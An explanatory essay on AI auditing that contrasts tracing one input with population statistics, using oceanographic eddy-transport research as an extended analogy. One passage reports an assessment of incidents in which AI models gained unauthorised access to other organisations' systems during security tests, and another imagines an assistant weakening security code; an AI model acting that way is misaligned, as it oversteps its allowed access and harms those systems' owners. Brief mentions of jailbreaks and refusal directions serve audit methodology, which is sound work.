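# Tracing one input or measuring many: what each can prove in an audit of a neural network

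## What is the difference between tracing one input and measuring a population?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters through repeated small corrections on example data, so engineers choose how the network learns without writing down what it learns. An audit tries to establish whether the trained network is safe enough for some use. In most audits, the auditor works from the outside, supplying inputs and looking for bad outputs.

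Two networks can give the same outputs on every test and still compute them differently, and one of them may fail on inputs the tests left out, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. So some auditors also look at the computation itself. They can inspect any number inside a network, but there are far too many to read them all. Instead, an auditor can trace a single input all the way to its output, or collect statistics of internal activity over many inputs. These methods give different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to use one where a claim needs the other.

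### A forward pass through a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which made this picture of the transformer standard, reports that this vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

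A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for every position up to that point, by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of the others, and then it adds in a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector out into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (these entries are the "neurons") and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Writing h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer number, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole layer is

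h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention[h(ℓ−1)]

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP[h′(ℓ)]

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is exactly the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory for this reason. The sum lets an auditor calculate how much each part contributed directly to a given answer. But the sum alone doesn't explain the answer, because each contribution depends on what earlier layers added. A part that contributes little directly may still have changed what a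 later part did.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In a model with 50 layers and a residual stream of 5,000 entries, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 250 million residual-stream activations in one forward pass, not counting neuron activations.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore tend to work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit that another program has learned from them, that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. When a feature is a direction, its strength on a given input is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They caution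 that finding one direction that controls refusals, for example, does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

### One prompt, or a million images

A trace is an account of how one input led, step by step through the network, to one output. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". To find out how, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from more readable features, corrected the substitute to match the original on this prompt, and worked out which features influenced which. They drew the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of these influences on a single prompt.

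Three main paths run through the graph, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word feed features that promote its first letter, and those feed a feature that promotes "DAG" as the next token. Other features, active inside acronyms, also push towards the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where attention goes, which their method holds fixed. So even here the explanation is incomplete, but it does address why this particular text got this continuation.

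A population statistic is a quantity computed from activations over many inputs, such as the mean activation of one neuron or the share of inputs on which a feature is active. It can also be a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect some property of the input or output. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) gives a visual example from a network that classifies photographs. The researchers ran one million images through the network and kept one activation vector from a random patch of each. They arranged the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones sat close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then generated a picture to represent each average.

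On the resulting map, animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground, then beaches and water. At the layer shown, there is no real distinction between lakes and oceans. No single photograph could reveal these patterns. But each cell averages many vectors, so it does not explain why the network labelled any one photograph as it did. According to the article, the map covers only the kinds of image in the sample, which here came from the network's own training data.

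It is tempting to think of traces as causal evidence and population statistics as mere correlation. That is a separate question. An auditor can watch one input or many, and can intervene on one input or many. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, describe the usual way to find the parts of a model behind a general skill, such as working out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. Researchers take a set D of prompts that need the skill, corrupt one internal connection e, and record how a performance measure L changes:

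score(e) = average over prompts x in D of [ L(x with e corrupted) − L(x) ]

The score is both causal and a population average. Averaging helps because it dilutes the score of a connection that ranks highly on one prompt by accident. In Wu and Barez's test on GPT-2 Small, a model with 32,491 such connections, the best 1,000 by average score recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the whole set. When they applied the same method to one prompt at a time, 1,000 connections recovered less than half on average. They then developed better methods for single prompts because they wanted to explain one answer to one user, which a circuit for a general skill does not do.

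*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of evidence about refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal across many prompts, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but the effect may not hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal. For a single prompt on which a jailbreak worked, researchers can look for the internal change that would have produced a refusal. The result holds for that forward pass, and extending it to other inputs requires further assumptions about how the model works.

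### Following the water, or watching one spot

Fluid mechanics has had a similar choice to make for more than two centuries. Price, in *Lagrangian and Eulerian representations of fluid flow*, an essay for oceanography students, starts with a cup of tea. Push the tea gently with a spoon and two small eddies form, spinning in opposite directions. You could put in a spot of cream and follow it around the cup. That is a Lagrangian description, an account of a flow that follows individual particles. Or you could stare at one place near the handle and note the speed and direction of whatever tea is passing. That is an Eulerian description, which records what happens at fixed points. (The names are slightly unfair, as Euler seems to have developed both.)

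Oceanographers measure currents in both ways. They track drifting floats by sound for up to several years, and they moor current meters in one place. Price stresses that there is only one flow. The velocity at a fixed point is, at each instant, the velocity of the parcel of water there. The two records can still look very different. Price's map of the western North Atlantic shows the Gulf Stream as a smooth current when near-surface measurements are averaged over roughly three decades, while several individual floats, drifting deeper, meander and sometimes travel in complete loops.

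A trace is like the track of a float, and a statistic of the activations at one layer is like the log of a current meter. This analogy needs testing before any argument about AI safety rests on it. It is already inexact in one way, because a current meter records passing parcels of water one after another and its readings need not be averaged, whereas a population statistic pools its inputs by definition.

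### Four kinds of safety claim

Whether an auditor should use a trace or a statistic as evidence depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes leaves the password check out of a login page. The auditor's report could contain any of these sentences.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | The auditor's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Why the model produced a given output on a given input | "On this request, the assistant omitted the password check because a feature for 'this is only a demo' was active." |
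| Existence | That the model contains a certain mechanism | "The assistant contains a mechanism that weakens security code when a request looks like a demo." |
| Frequency | How often a behaviour or mechanism occurs over a stated range of inputs | "The mechanism is active on about 2% of customers' coding requests." |
| Universal | That something never happens, or always happens, over a stated range of inputs | "The assistant never omits the password check on a customer's request." |

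The sentences sound alike, and it is easy to slide from one to another, particularly from "we found the mechanism" to "this is what the model does". One well-established case is enough for an existence claim but leaves the frequency almost entirely unknown. A universal claim is a frequency claim with the rate set at exactly 0% or 100%. It is much harder to support, because an auditor would often see no failures in a sample even if failures were merely rare. Barez and colleagues similarly note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

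A single audit can mix these claims. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The assessment examines why a model carried on in one transcript (an incident claim) and estimates how often models repeat the harmful behaviour in a re-creation of the scenario (a frequency claim). It also reports that a search of several hundred million transcripts found no other case as severe. This is close to a universal claim, but it covers only those transcripts and depends on how reliably the search finds such cases. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

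### A quantity that averages to zero

A toy example shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose one internal number in a model, q, is +1 on half of the auditor's test inputs and −1 on the other half. The model's last step outputs "yes" when q is positive and "no" when q is negative, and nothing else affects the answer.

The mean of q is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0. An auditor who computes the mean of every internal quantity and dismisses those near zero as inactive will dismiss q, the one number that determines every answer. Tracing a single input can show that q determines the answer on that input. Suppose q is +1 and the last step uses it to output "yes". If the auditor changes q to −1, leaves everything else alone, and runs the last step again, the output becomes "no".

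An auditor can detect q's activity with population statistics other than the mean. The variance of q is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is 1 − 0 = 1, while an idle quantity that is always zero has a variance of 0. The auditor can also split the inputs by output, which gives a mean q of +1 for the "yes" answers and −1 for the "no" answers. Either result would give the auditor a reason to look at q again.

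Averaging the results of interventions can go wrong in the same way as averaging q. Suppose the score for "yes" is q. Flipping the sign of q lowers that score by 2 on half of the inputs and raises it by 2 on the other half, so the average change is zero. If the auditor instead records the score of whichever answer the model originally gave, every flip lowers it by 2, so the average change is −2.

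Even the better statistics cannot distinguish a number that later steps use from an unused copy of it. If a second number, r, always equals q but no later step uses r, the two have the same mean, the same variance and the same means within each output class, and nothing else in their activity differs. To tell them apart, the auditor has to follow the computation forward, or change r and see that the answer stays the same.

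The trace cannot show how often q is +1. Let p be the share of inputs on which q is +1. The traced input had q = +1, so the auditor learns only that p is greater than zero. It could be one in a million or every input. Flipping q by hand does not help, because it shows what the model would output if q were −1, not whether any real input makes q −1. If "yes" means going along with a dangerous request, a regulator would want to know p. Finding it requires measuring q over many inputs, and the mean is useful here. When q can only be +1 or −1, its mean is 2p − 1, so a mean of zero puts p at exactly one half.

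## What did oceanographers learn from comparing fields with particle paths?

During the 2010s, oceanographers' estimates of how much water the ocean's eddies carry differed by a factor of ten or more. Some oceanographers worked from maps of the sea surface, an Eulerian record, and assumed that each eddy kept its water as it moved. Others used the same kind of satellite data to calculate where the water would go, and found that most of it leaked out. Since the data was similar, much of the difference came from how they analyzed it. The dispute is therefore a useful precedent for an auditor who has to choose between a statistic and a trace.

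### Finding an eddy from space

Mesoscale eddies are rotating currents tens to hundreds of kilometres across that last for weeks or months. They move heat and salt around the ocean, but most climate models use grids too coarse to represent individual eddies, so modellers need a formula for their average effect.

Satellites detect eddies by measuring the height of the sea surface with radar. An eddy shows up as a low mound or a shallow dip, often only centimetres high. Water doesn't simply run down the slope, because the force from the slope is nearly balanced by the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. Instead it flows along the height contours. If η is the height of the surface, x points east and y points north, then

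eastward velocity = −(g/f) × ∂η/∂y

northward velocity = (g/f) × ∂η/∂x

where g is the acceleration of gravity and f depends on latitude. A closed height contour therefore marks a closed loop of current. In the most widely used method, software draws the outermost closed contour around each mound or dip, then links it to a similar shape nearby on the next map. The resulting track can run for months. It looks like the track of a float, but it follows a shape, and nothing in the procedure checks that the water inside is the same.

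In 2011, Chelton and colleagues, who compiled the standard eddy census, proposed a test for whether an eddy traps water. They argued that it should if U/c is greater than 1, where U is the speed at which water circles the eddy and c is the speed at which the eddy travels. This is sound for an eddy that moves steadily and keeps its shape, but real eddies change shape all the time.

### The same shape with different water

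An eddy can persist while the water in it escapes, just as a traffic jam can last for an hour while every car in it gets out within minutes. *Objective Detection of Oceanic Eddies and the Agulhas Leakage* (Beron-Vera, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example of a flow that looks like an eddy in every snapshot but traps nothing.

A simple version works as follows. Suppose water turns about a centre at 2 radians per unit of time. It also stretches away from the centre along one axis at a rate of 1, and is squeezed towards the centre at the same rate along the perpendicular axis. If the axes stay fixed, the rotation keeps carrying water out of the stretching direction and into the squeezing direction, so every particle goes round a closed ellipse. Now let the axes turn too, at the same 2 radians per unit of time. Each snapshot still shows closed ellipses, only at a different angle.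 But a particle on the stretching axis now stays on it, and its distance r from the centre grows as

r(t) = r(0) × e^t

After five units of time, the particle is about 150 times as far away. The "eddy" never travels, so c is zero, U/c is infinite, and it passes the test at least as easily as any real eddy could.

An observer who turned with the axes would see no closed loops. Whether the water leaves can't depend on how the observer moves, so a method that gives different observers different answers isn't a reliable way to tell. In mechanics, the requirement that all observers get the same answer is called objectivity.

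### Estimates that assumed trapping

Two prominent studies in 2014 nevertheless used tracked shapes to estimate transport. In *Global heat and salt transports by eddy movement*, Dong, McWilliams and colleagues combined eddy tracks with temperature and salinity profiles from Argo, a global fleet of instrumented floats. They calculated how much heat and salt each eddy contained and assumed that it exchanged none with its surroundings while it lasted. They concluded that eddy transports are "mainly due to individual eddy movements".

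Zhang and Wang (2014), in *Oceanic mass transport by mesoscale eddies*, used a different boundary, a closed contour of potential vorticity (a measure of spin that also accounts for the layering of the water), and assumed that no water crossed it. They estimated that eddies in the subtropics carry about 30 million cubic metres of water westward each second, comparable to the flow of the great ocean gyres.

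The approach was attractive because tracking a limited number of eddies is far easier than observing a whole turbulent ocean in detail. But all the transport figures depended on the assumption that eddies trap water, which researchers could not test using eddy tracks.

Beron-Vera and colleagues had already found reason to doubt it. They took satellite-derived currents in the South Atlantic from 24 November 2006 and calculated how the water inside various eddy boundaries would move. Most of the boundaries drawn from sea surface height stretched into filaments and leaked within weeks, even where U/c stayed above 1 for at least 90 days. On the starting date, the clockwise and anticlockwise eddies identified by the height method contained a total of 350,000 cubic kilometres of warm water, while eddies that held together over the next 90 days contained 15,000.

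Some eddies do trap water, though. One of the coherent eddies, which the researchers had identified from 90 days of data, kept its water for 540 days in the simulation. Satellite images, which were independent of the calculation, also showed a patch of chlorophyll travelling inside it for about six months.

### Why one float would not settle it

Releasing a float in an eddy would settle the matter only for that float. Haller (2015), in *Lagrangian Coherent Structures*, warns against using individual particle paths to judge a model of a flow, because the paths are too sensitive to where the particle starts.

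If the distance between two neighbouring particles doubles every five days, a starting error of 1 kilometre grows to 128 kilometres after 35 days, about the width of an eddy. An accurate model could then put a simulated float in the wrong current, while a poor model might put it in the right one by luck. Haller writes that such comparisons are "virtually guaranteed to produce poor results".

The real float's record is still a true account of where that float went, but water released a kilometre away may have gone somewhere quite different. Haller suggests looking for the boundaries that organise many paths, since these are much less sensitive to small errors. Another option is to average over the paths.

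### From many paths to a flux

In 1921 the physicist G. I. Taylor found a link between how far particles wander and how much heat, salt or dye a turbulent flow carries past a fixed line. The argument is short. Suppose average temperature changes northwards by G degrees per metre, and each parcel of water keeps its temperature as it moves. A parcel that has moved north by a distance ΔY differs from the average temperature of its new surroundings by

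c′ = −G × ΔY

If its northward velocity is v, it contributes v × c′ to the northward flux. Averaging over many parcels gives

mean flux = −G × mean(v × ΔY)

Velocity is the rate of change of displacement, so v × ΔY is half the rate of change of ΔY². Therefore

mean flux = −K × G, where K = ½ × d/dt [mean of ΔY²]

An oceanographer can measure the left-hand side by recording velocity and temperature together at fixed places. K comes entirely from particle paths. So statistics over many paths can recover a quantity that belongs to the field. If K is a steady 1,000 square metres a second, then after 30 days parcels are typically about 72 kilometres north or south of where they started.

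The square matters for the same reason that variance mattered for q in the earlier toy example. If the parcels' northward and southward movements cancel, the mean displacement is zero however far they travel. A single path gives only one value of ΔY², which could be almost any size.

Taylor's derivation assumes that the turbulence has the same statistics everywhere and at all times, and that there is no average current. The ocean satisfies neither condition exactly. Abernathey and Haller (2018), in *Transport by Lagrangian Vortices in the Eastern Pacific*, accounted for the average current by measuring each particle's displacement relative to the mean for all particles that started at its latitude. They could then ask what fraction of the north–south transport comes from trapped water.

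### Eight million particles

Abernathey and Haller covered a sector of the Pacific between 180° and 130° west with a grid of 8.19 million simulated particles. They moved the particles with satellite-derived currents from 1993 to 2014, resetting them to the grid every 30 days, then repeated the simulation with intervals of 90 and 270 days.

To find vortices that kept their water, they averaged the strength of rotation along each particle's path:

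A(x₀) = (1/T) × ∫ |ζ′| dt

Here x₀ is the particle's starting point, T is the length of the interval, and ζ′ is the local spin of the water minus its average over the whole region. The integral runs along the particle's path. When A is plotted at each starting point, a peak marks the centre of a vortex, and the outermost closed, convex contour around the peak marks the vortex's edge. Particles along that edge have rotated by the same average amount, much like parts of a solid body.

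They found 41,875 such vortices over the 30-day intervals, 1,182 over the 90-day intervals and one over the 270-day intervals. The height-based census had 2,076 eddies lasting at least 270 days. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a vortex that lasted 300 days would usually straddle two of the fixed 270-day intervals and go uncounted. That could explain part of the roughly 2,000-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

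The height method was partly right, since the eddies it identified travelled west at speeds similar to those of coherent vortices, although the coherent vortices had only about half the radius. The mistake was to infer from a moving shape in the height field that a body of water was moving with it.

To measure transport, Abernathey and Haller calculated K twice, once with all the particles and once counting only the displacements of those inside coherent cores. The cores of 30-day vortices contributed at most 0.5% of K at any latitude, although they covered up to 2.5% of the sea surface. They moved water north and south less than randomly chosen patches of the same size would have. The cores of 90-day vortices contributed about a tenth as much to K as the 30-day cores.

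Abernathey and Haller estimated westward transport at about 3 million cubic metres a second, compared with about 30 million from Zhang and Wang. This comparison is rougher because satellites can't measure how deep an eddy goes, so Abernathey and Haller assumed a depth of 500 metres for every eddy.

Eddies are still important, but they probably move heat mainly by stirring. As an eddy turns, it draws long filaments of warm and cold water past each other around its edge, and these filaments carry heat across latitudes without staying inside an eddy.

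Liu, He and colleagues (2022) reported similar results in *Diagnostics of Coherent Eddy Transport in the South China Sea*. They identified 1,751 eddies from sea surface height and followed simulated particles that began inside them. On average, more than 80% of the original water had leaked out by the end of an eddy's life. Coherent eddies accounted for less than 5% of the total eddy transport, both east–west and north–south. The usual test for trapping, U/c, did not predict leakage, which was about the same whatever its value. An earlier study in an idealised model found leakage of more than 50%, which suggests that the figure varies with the setting.

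Field data remain good evidence about transport if the calculation does not assume trapping. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct vertical structures of global eddy heat and salt transports*, combined satellite-derived currents with more than two million Argo profiles. They averaged the product of velocity and temperature fluctuations, which is the left-hand side of Taylor's relation. This average measures the heat that eddies carry past a latitude but does not identify which water carried it. They found that subtropical eddies carry heat towards the poles near the surface and towards the equator at depth, so the two nearly cancel in the total.

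### How much should count as trapped?

Abernathey and Haller say their figure may be a lower bound. They count only water that stays inside a strictly coherent core for the whole interval, which excludes water that an eddy drags around its edge for part of the journey.

*The life cycle of a coherent Lagrangian Agulhas ring* (Wang, Beron-Vera and Olascoaga, 2016) shows how much this can matter. Agulhas rings are large eddies that form near the southern tip of Africa and carry some Indian Ocean water into the Atlantic. An earlier study by the same group found that long-lived rings had coherent cores only about 50 kilometres wide. But Froyland and colleagues reported in 2015 that rings decay slowly and that this decay can be seen in the sea surface height.

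Wang and colleagues re-examined the ring that Froyland's group had tracked. Within five months of 31 March 1999, the area inside the largest boundary that was still coherent fell from about 45,000 to 7,500 square kilometres. By that measure the ring was decaying quickly, but about 70% of its original water stayed together for roughly two years because new short-lived barriers kept forming around it. Wang and colleagues had to repeat the search for boundaries from successive dates to find these barriers, because a search from the first date alone misses them.

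If every Agulhas ring behaved like this one, the group's earlier transport estimates would be too low by a factor of ten, but the rings would still carry only a small part of the Indian Ocean water that enters the Atlantic. The height contours stayed closed even after the ring had filamented vigorously, so an observer with only the height map would have correctly concluded that the ring was long-lived but missed its end.

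Barabinot, Speich and Carton (2025), in *Assessing the thermohaline coherence of mesoscale eddies*, distinguish kinematic coherence, which means that an eddy's pattern of flow persists, from material coherence, which means that the eddy keeps its water. They consider the strict material definition too restrictive, partly because an eddy can carry water around its edge after its core has broken down. Using ship measurements from below the surface of 25 eddies, they also found that surface data alone could not establish whether an eddy held a distinct body of water. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because the millions of simulated particles moved in surface currents calculated from the same satellite height maps that had misled the earlier studies.

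So the information about trapping was, to a considerable extent, already in the velocity field, and a better field measure might get at some of it without following any particles. Serra and Haller (2016), in *Forecasting Long-Lived Lagrangian Vortices from their Objective Eulerian Footprints*, built one. For each candidate vortex at a single instant, they calculated

persistence = strength of rotation ÷ rate of leakage across the boundary

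They defined both quantities so that every observer would get the same answer. Then they tested the measure on South Atlantic data for 24 November 2006, calculating particle paths over the next four months to find how long each vortex lasted. The correlation between persistence and lifetime was about 0.7, against less than 0.5 for the usual field measures. Eight of the ten vortices with the highest scores were long-lived. The test covered only one region on one date, and a later collision with another eddy can't be predicted from a snapshot. But it shows that a field measurement can support a forecast about particles once researchers have checked the measurement against particle paths.

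## Why do methods for finding coherent structures disagree?

Researchers can follow the same simulated particles and still draw different boundaries around an eddy, or disagree about whether there is one. In 2017 one group compared twelve methods on the same three flows and found that the results often differed widely. Much of the disagreement arose because the methods define a coherent structure differently, but some methods also had faults that the differences in definition don't explain.

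### The skeleton behind the paths

A coherent structure is a region or boundary in a flow that keeps its identity and organises the motion around it. Haller recommends studying these structures instead of single paths, and calls them a "robust skeleton" behind the flow's patterns. They include the edges of vortices, the cores of jets (narrow, fast currents), and lines of particles that repel their neighbours, so that the water on either side moves apart.

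Many of the methods begin with the flow map F, which takes each particle's starting position to its position at the end of a chosen time interval. The gradient of this map, ∇F, is a matrix that describes what happens to small gaps between particles. Two particles that start a tiny displacement d apart finish ∇F d apart, and the square of their final distance is

|∇F d|² = dᵀ C d, where C = (∇F)ᵀ ∇F

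The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. C is the Cauchy–Green strain tensor. It records how much the flow has stretched the water in each direction but leaves out how far the water has turned. In two dimensions it has two characteristic numbers, or eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₂ the larger. A small circle of particles becomes an ellipse whose half-axes are √λ₁ and √λ₂ times the original radius. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, or FTLE, turns the larger stretch into a rate:

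FTLE = (1/T) × ln √λ₂

where T is the length of the interval.

Suppose the flow moves a particle from (x, y) to (3x, y/3) over two days. Then ∇F has 3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C is also diagonal, with entries 9 and 1/9. The larger eigenvalue of C is 9, so the FTLE is ½ × ln 3, or about 0.55 per day. Two particles that start 1 kilometre apart in the x direction end up 3 kilometres apart.

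Researchers calculate the FTLE for a grid of starting points and plot the values. Ridges of high values suggest repelling lines. The formula needs only a differentiable map from starting points to end points, so researchers can also apply it to the layers of a neural network.

### Twelve methods and three flows

*A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection* (Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues, 2017) tested two broad types of method. Diagnostics such as the FTLE assign a number to each starting point, and the user mostly has to look for patterns on the resulting map. Analytic methods start from a mathematical definition of coherence and solve for the structures that satisfy it.

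The first test flow was the Bickley jet, an eastward jet defined by formulas, with three waves travelling along it and six vortices beside it. The researchers followed half a million particles through it for 11 days. They also used a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence, in which vortices wander and sometimes merge, and the winds around Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which they reconstructed from video the Cassini spacecraft took in 2000.

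To judge a prediction, they carried the predicted region forward with the flow. If it held together without much folding or trailing filaments, they accepted it as a structure and recorded a false negative for any method that had missed it. If it broke up, they recorded a false positive for the method that had predicted it. This is a much better test than asking whether a map looks plausible. But a structure that all twelve methods missed would not count against any of them, and they still had to judge how much folding was too much.

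The results for the jet show how far apart reasonable methods can be:

| Method | What it treats as coherent | Vortices found, out of six | Jet found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | For vortices, closed curves that stretch by the same factor all the way round | Three | Yes |
| LAVD | Closed curves of particles that rotate by the same average amount | Six | No |
| Transfer operator, leading vector | The two regions that exchange the least water | None | Yes |
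| Spectral clustering, first six vectors | Groups of particles that stay close together | Six | No |
| Fuzzy clustering | Groups of particles that stay near a shared average path | Rough indications, without clear edges | No |

Lagrangian-averaged vorticity deviation (LAVD) is the measure of rotation that Abernathey and Haller used in the Pacific. It allows a vortex to trail filaments around its edge as long as they keep turning with it, whereas the geodesic method allows none. When Hadjighasem and colleagues carried the regions forward, all six vortices held together reasonably well, but only three stayed free of filaments. The geodesic method correctly identified those three but was too strict to find the others.

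The transfer operator method divides the flow into small boxes and counts how many particles go from each box to every other. It uses these counts to calculate a series of vectors, each giving a possible way to divide the flow. The leading vector split the flow along the core of the jet, which is a real barrier between north and south. The vortices appeared in later vectors, but the method has no rule for how many vectors to inspect. Spectral clustering had the opposite problem. The jet appeared only in the seventh vector, because its particles move at different speeds and drift apart, and a user would have had no reason to look there.

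In the turbulent flow, LAVD again found smaller vortices that the geodesic method missed. Spectral clustering found the vortices that both methods had found, plus some oddly shaped patches. These patches stayed together until the end of the test, but Hadjighasem and colleagues doubt that they would survive a change in the time interval. They might be useful for a forecast over a fixed period even if they are not lasting features of the flow.

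The methods agreed better on Jupiter. Spectral clustering, LAVD and the geodesic method gave very similar boundaries around the Great Red Spot, and all three stayed coherent when the researchers advected them forward in time. When methods with different definitions agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

### Ridges, clusters and arbitrary patterns

Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement. An FTLE ridge, for example, may mark a place where layers of water slide past each other. Suppose a second flow carries (x, y) to (x + 8y/3, y) over two days. Each layer moves sideways at its own steady speed, so nothing is repelled. But C again has eigenvalues of 9 and 1/9, so the FTLE is 0.55 per day, exactly as in the earlier example. Over four days, it falls to about 0.43 per day for the sliding layers and stays at 0.55 for the stretching flow. Using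 a longer interval can therefore help to distinguish the two flows, which isn't possible from one map.

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Lagrangian Coherent Structure Detection Methods* (Badza, 2022) includes a clear example of this in a software test. In a straight channel where all the fluid moves parallel to the walls, the FTLE is zero along the centre and highest at the walls. The high values reflect only the difference in speed between neighbouring layers.

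The choice of interval causes other problems. *Within-Cluster Variability Exponent for Identifying Coherent Structures in Dynamical Systems* (2022) points out that the FTLE uses only the start and end of each path. A strong feature can vanish if the flow runs a little longer. Researchers often recalculate the map for successive intervals and treat the moving ridge as one structure. Haller gives an example where the ridge stays still while the most strongly repelling line of particles moves away from it.

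Some methods also depend on choices the user must make. Fuzzy clustering requires the number of clusters in advance, and Hadjighasem and colleagues chose six for the jet, 20 for the turbulence and four for Jupiter. In the turbulent flow, it still missed two large, highly coherent vortices, and some of the irregular clusters it reported broke up. A method that repeatedly splits regions using the transfer operator had no natural stopping point and kept dividing even uniform regions. Its results also changed substantially when the researchers used smaller boxes.

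Hadjighasem and colleagues also compared the diagnostics with arbitrary patterns. For example, one could paint stripes across the final map and colour each starting point by the stripe where its particle ended up. The colours vary smoothly inside a vortex, because neighbouring particles there finish near each other, and are scrambled elsewhere. This contrast makes the vortex visible even though the stripes have nothing to do with vortices.

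The researchers found that arbitrary patterns did about as well as the heuristic diagnostics, which rest on intuition rather than a proven link to coherence. So a vortex on such a diagnostic's map is some evidence that the vortex exists, but hardly any that the reasoning behind the diagnostic is correct.

### Four requirements, one of them disputed

From these results, Hadjighasem and colleagues proposed that any new method should meet four requirements:

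1. It gives all observers the same answer, however they move (objectivity).
2. It states quantitatively what a coherent structure is and how to extract one.
3. It finds at least most of the structures in realistic flows that never repeat.
4. Its structures satisfy the method's own definition of coherence when researchers carry them forward with the flow.

The third requirement rules out relying on easy examples. Two years earlier, *Lagrangian Based Methods for Coherent Structure Detection* (Allshouse and Peacock, 2015) had compared four methods on the double gyre, a simple model that Hadjighasem and colleagues consider too idealised to validate a method. The fourth requirement can expose a method whose mathematics is sound but whose definition of coherence is not useful.

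Objectivity is more controversial. Suppose one observer records a particle's position as x and another records it as y, with

x = Q(t) y + b(t)

where Q is a rotation and b is a shift, and both can change over time. A quantity is objective if the two observers calculate the same value for the same particle. The FTLE qualifies. The second observer's flow-map gradient is Q(t₁)ᵀ ∇F Q(t₀), where t₀ and t₁ are the start and end times, so that observer's strain tensor is Q(t₀)ᵀ C Q(t₀). The final rotation has cancelled out, and the initial one only turns the axes, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

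The trajectory-length method, also called the method of Lagrangian descriptors, does not qualify. It maps the distance M that each particle travels and looks for abrupt changes. An observer who moves with a particle records a distance of zero for it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Lagrangian Descriptors* (Lopesino, Balibrea-Iniesta and colleagues, 2017) defends the method and argues that objectivity is not even desirable. Its example is a fluid at rest. To a stationary observer no particle moves and M is zero everywhere, but to a rotating observer every particle travels in a circle and M increases with distance from the centre. M describes the paths correctly in both cases, whereas LAVD is zero in both and so doesn't distinguish them.

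This is true, but whether it matters depends on the question. Researchers who want to know what the paths look like to a given observer need a measure that changes with the observer. But if they want to know which water stays together, LAVD should give both observers the same result, because they are looking at the same still water.

Lopesino and colleagues make a better argument using the rotating flow described earlier, whose snapshots show closed ellipses although its water escapes. The values of M depend on the observer there too, but the map of M has sharp creases along the true directions of stretching and squeezing, and the creases turn with those directions. So a non-objective measure can still reveal the right boundaries. However, their proofs cover only a few simple types of two-dimensional flow, and in the turbulence test, contours of M made one vortex look much smaller than it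 was.

Critics and defenders have also disagreed about how to read the map. Ruiz-Herrera, whose *Performance of Lagrangian Descriptors and their variants in incompressible flows* (2015) treats objectivity as a prerequisite for reliable predictions, published examples of simple flows in which the contours of M did not reveal the boundaries. In *Response to "Limitations of the Method of Lagrangian Descriptors"* (2016), Balibrea-Iniesta, Curbelo and colleagues replied that users should look at the slope of M instead, and showed that the slope changes sign at the boundaries in those examples.

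A change of sign is weak evidence by itself. When the fluid is at rest, the slope of the rotating observer's M also changes sign across any line through the centre, though there is no boundary there. The defenders acknowledge that a precise account of what to look for came only in 2015, six years after the method was introduced. That is a good argument for the second requirement.

### Can a single path reveal a structure?

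Drifting floats are often too sparse to produce a map, so oceanographers would like to detect structures from one float's path at a time. Haller and Aksamit (2021), in *Quasi-Objective Coherent Structure Diagnostics from Single Trajectories*, proposed measures of stretching and rotation for this purpose. They relaxed the demand for objectivity and argued that their measures approximate objective ones for observers who satisfy certain conditions.

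Theisel, Friederici and Günther (2023), in *On the Objectivity and Quasi-Objectivity of TSE and TRA*, showed that the supporting theorems were wrong. The stretching measure depends on how a particle's speed changes between the start and end of its path, and speed depends on the observer. In one counterexample, with a scaling constant of 1, a stationary observer gets a stretching rate of 0.88, while an observer moving steadily at one unit of speed along both axes gets 1.04. Haller's group had already published a correction with a new condition, but Theisel and colleagues found a counterexample to that as well.

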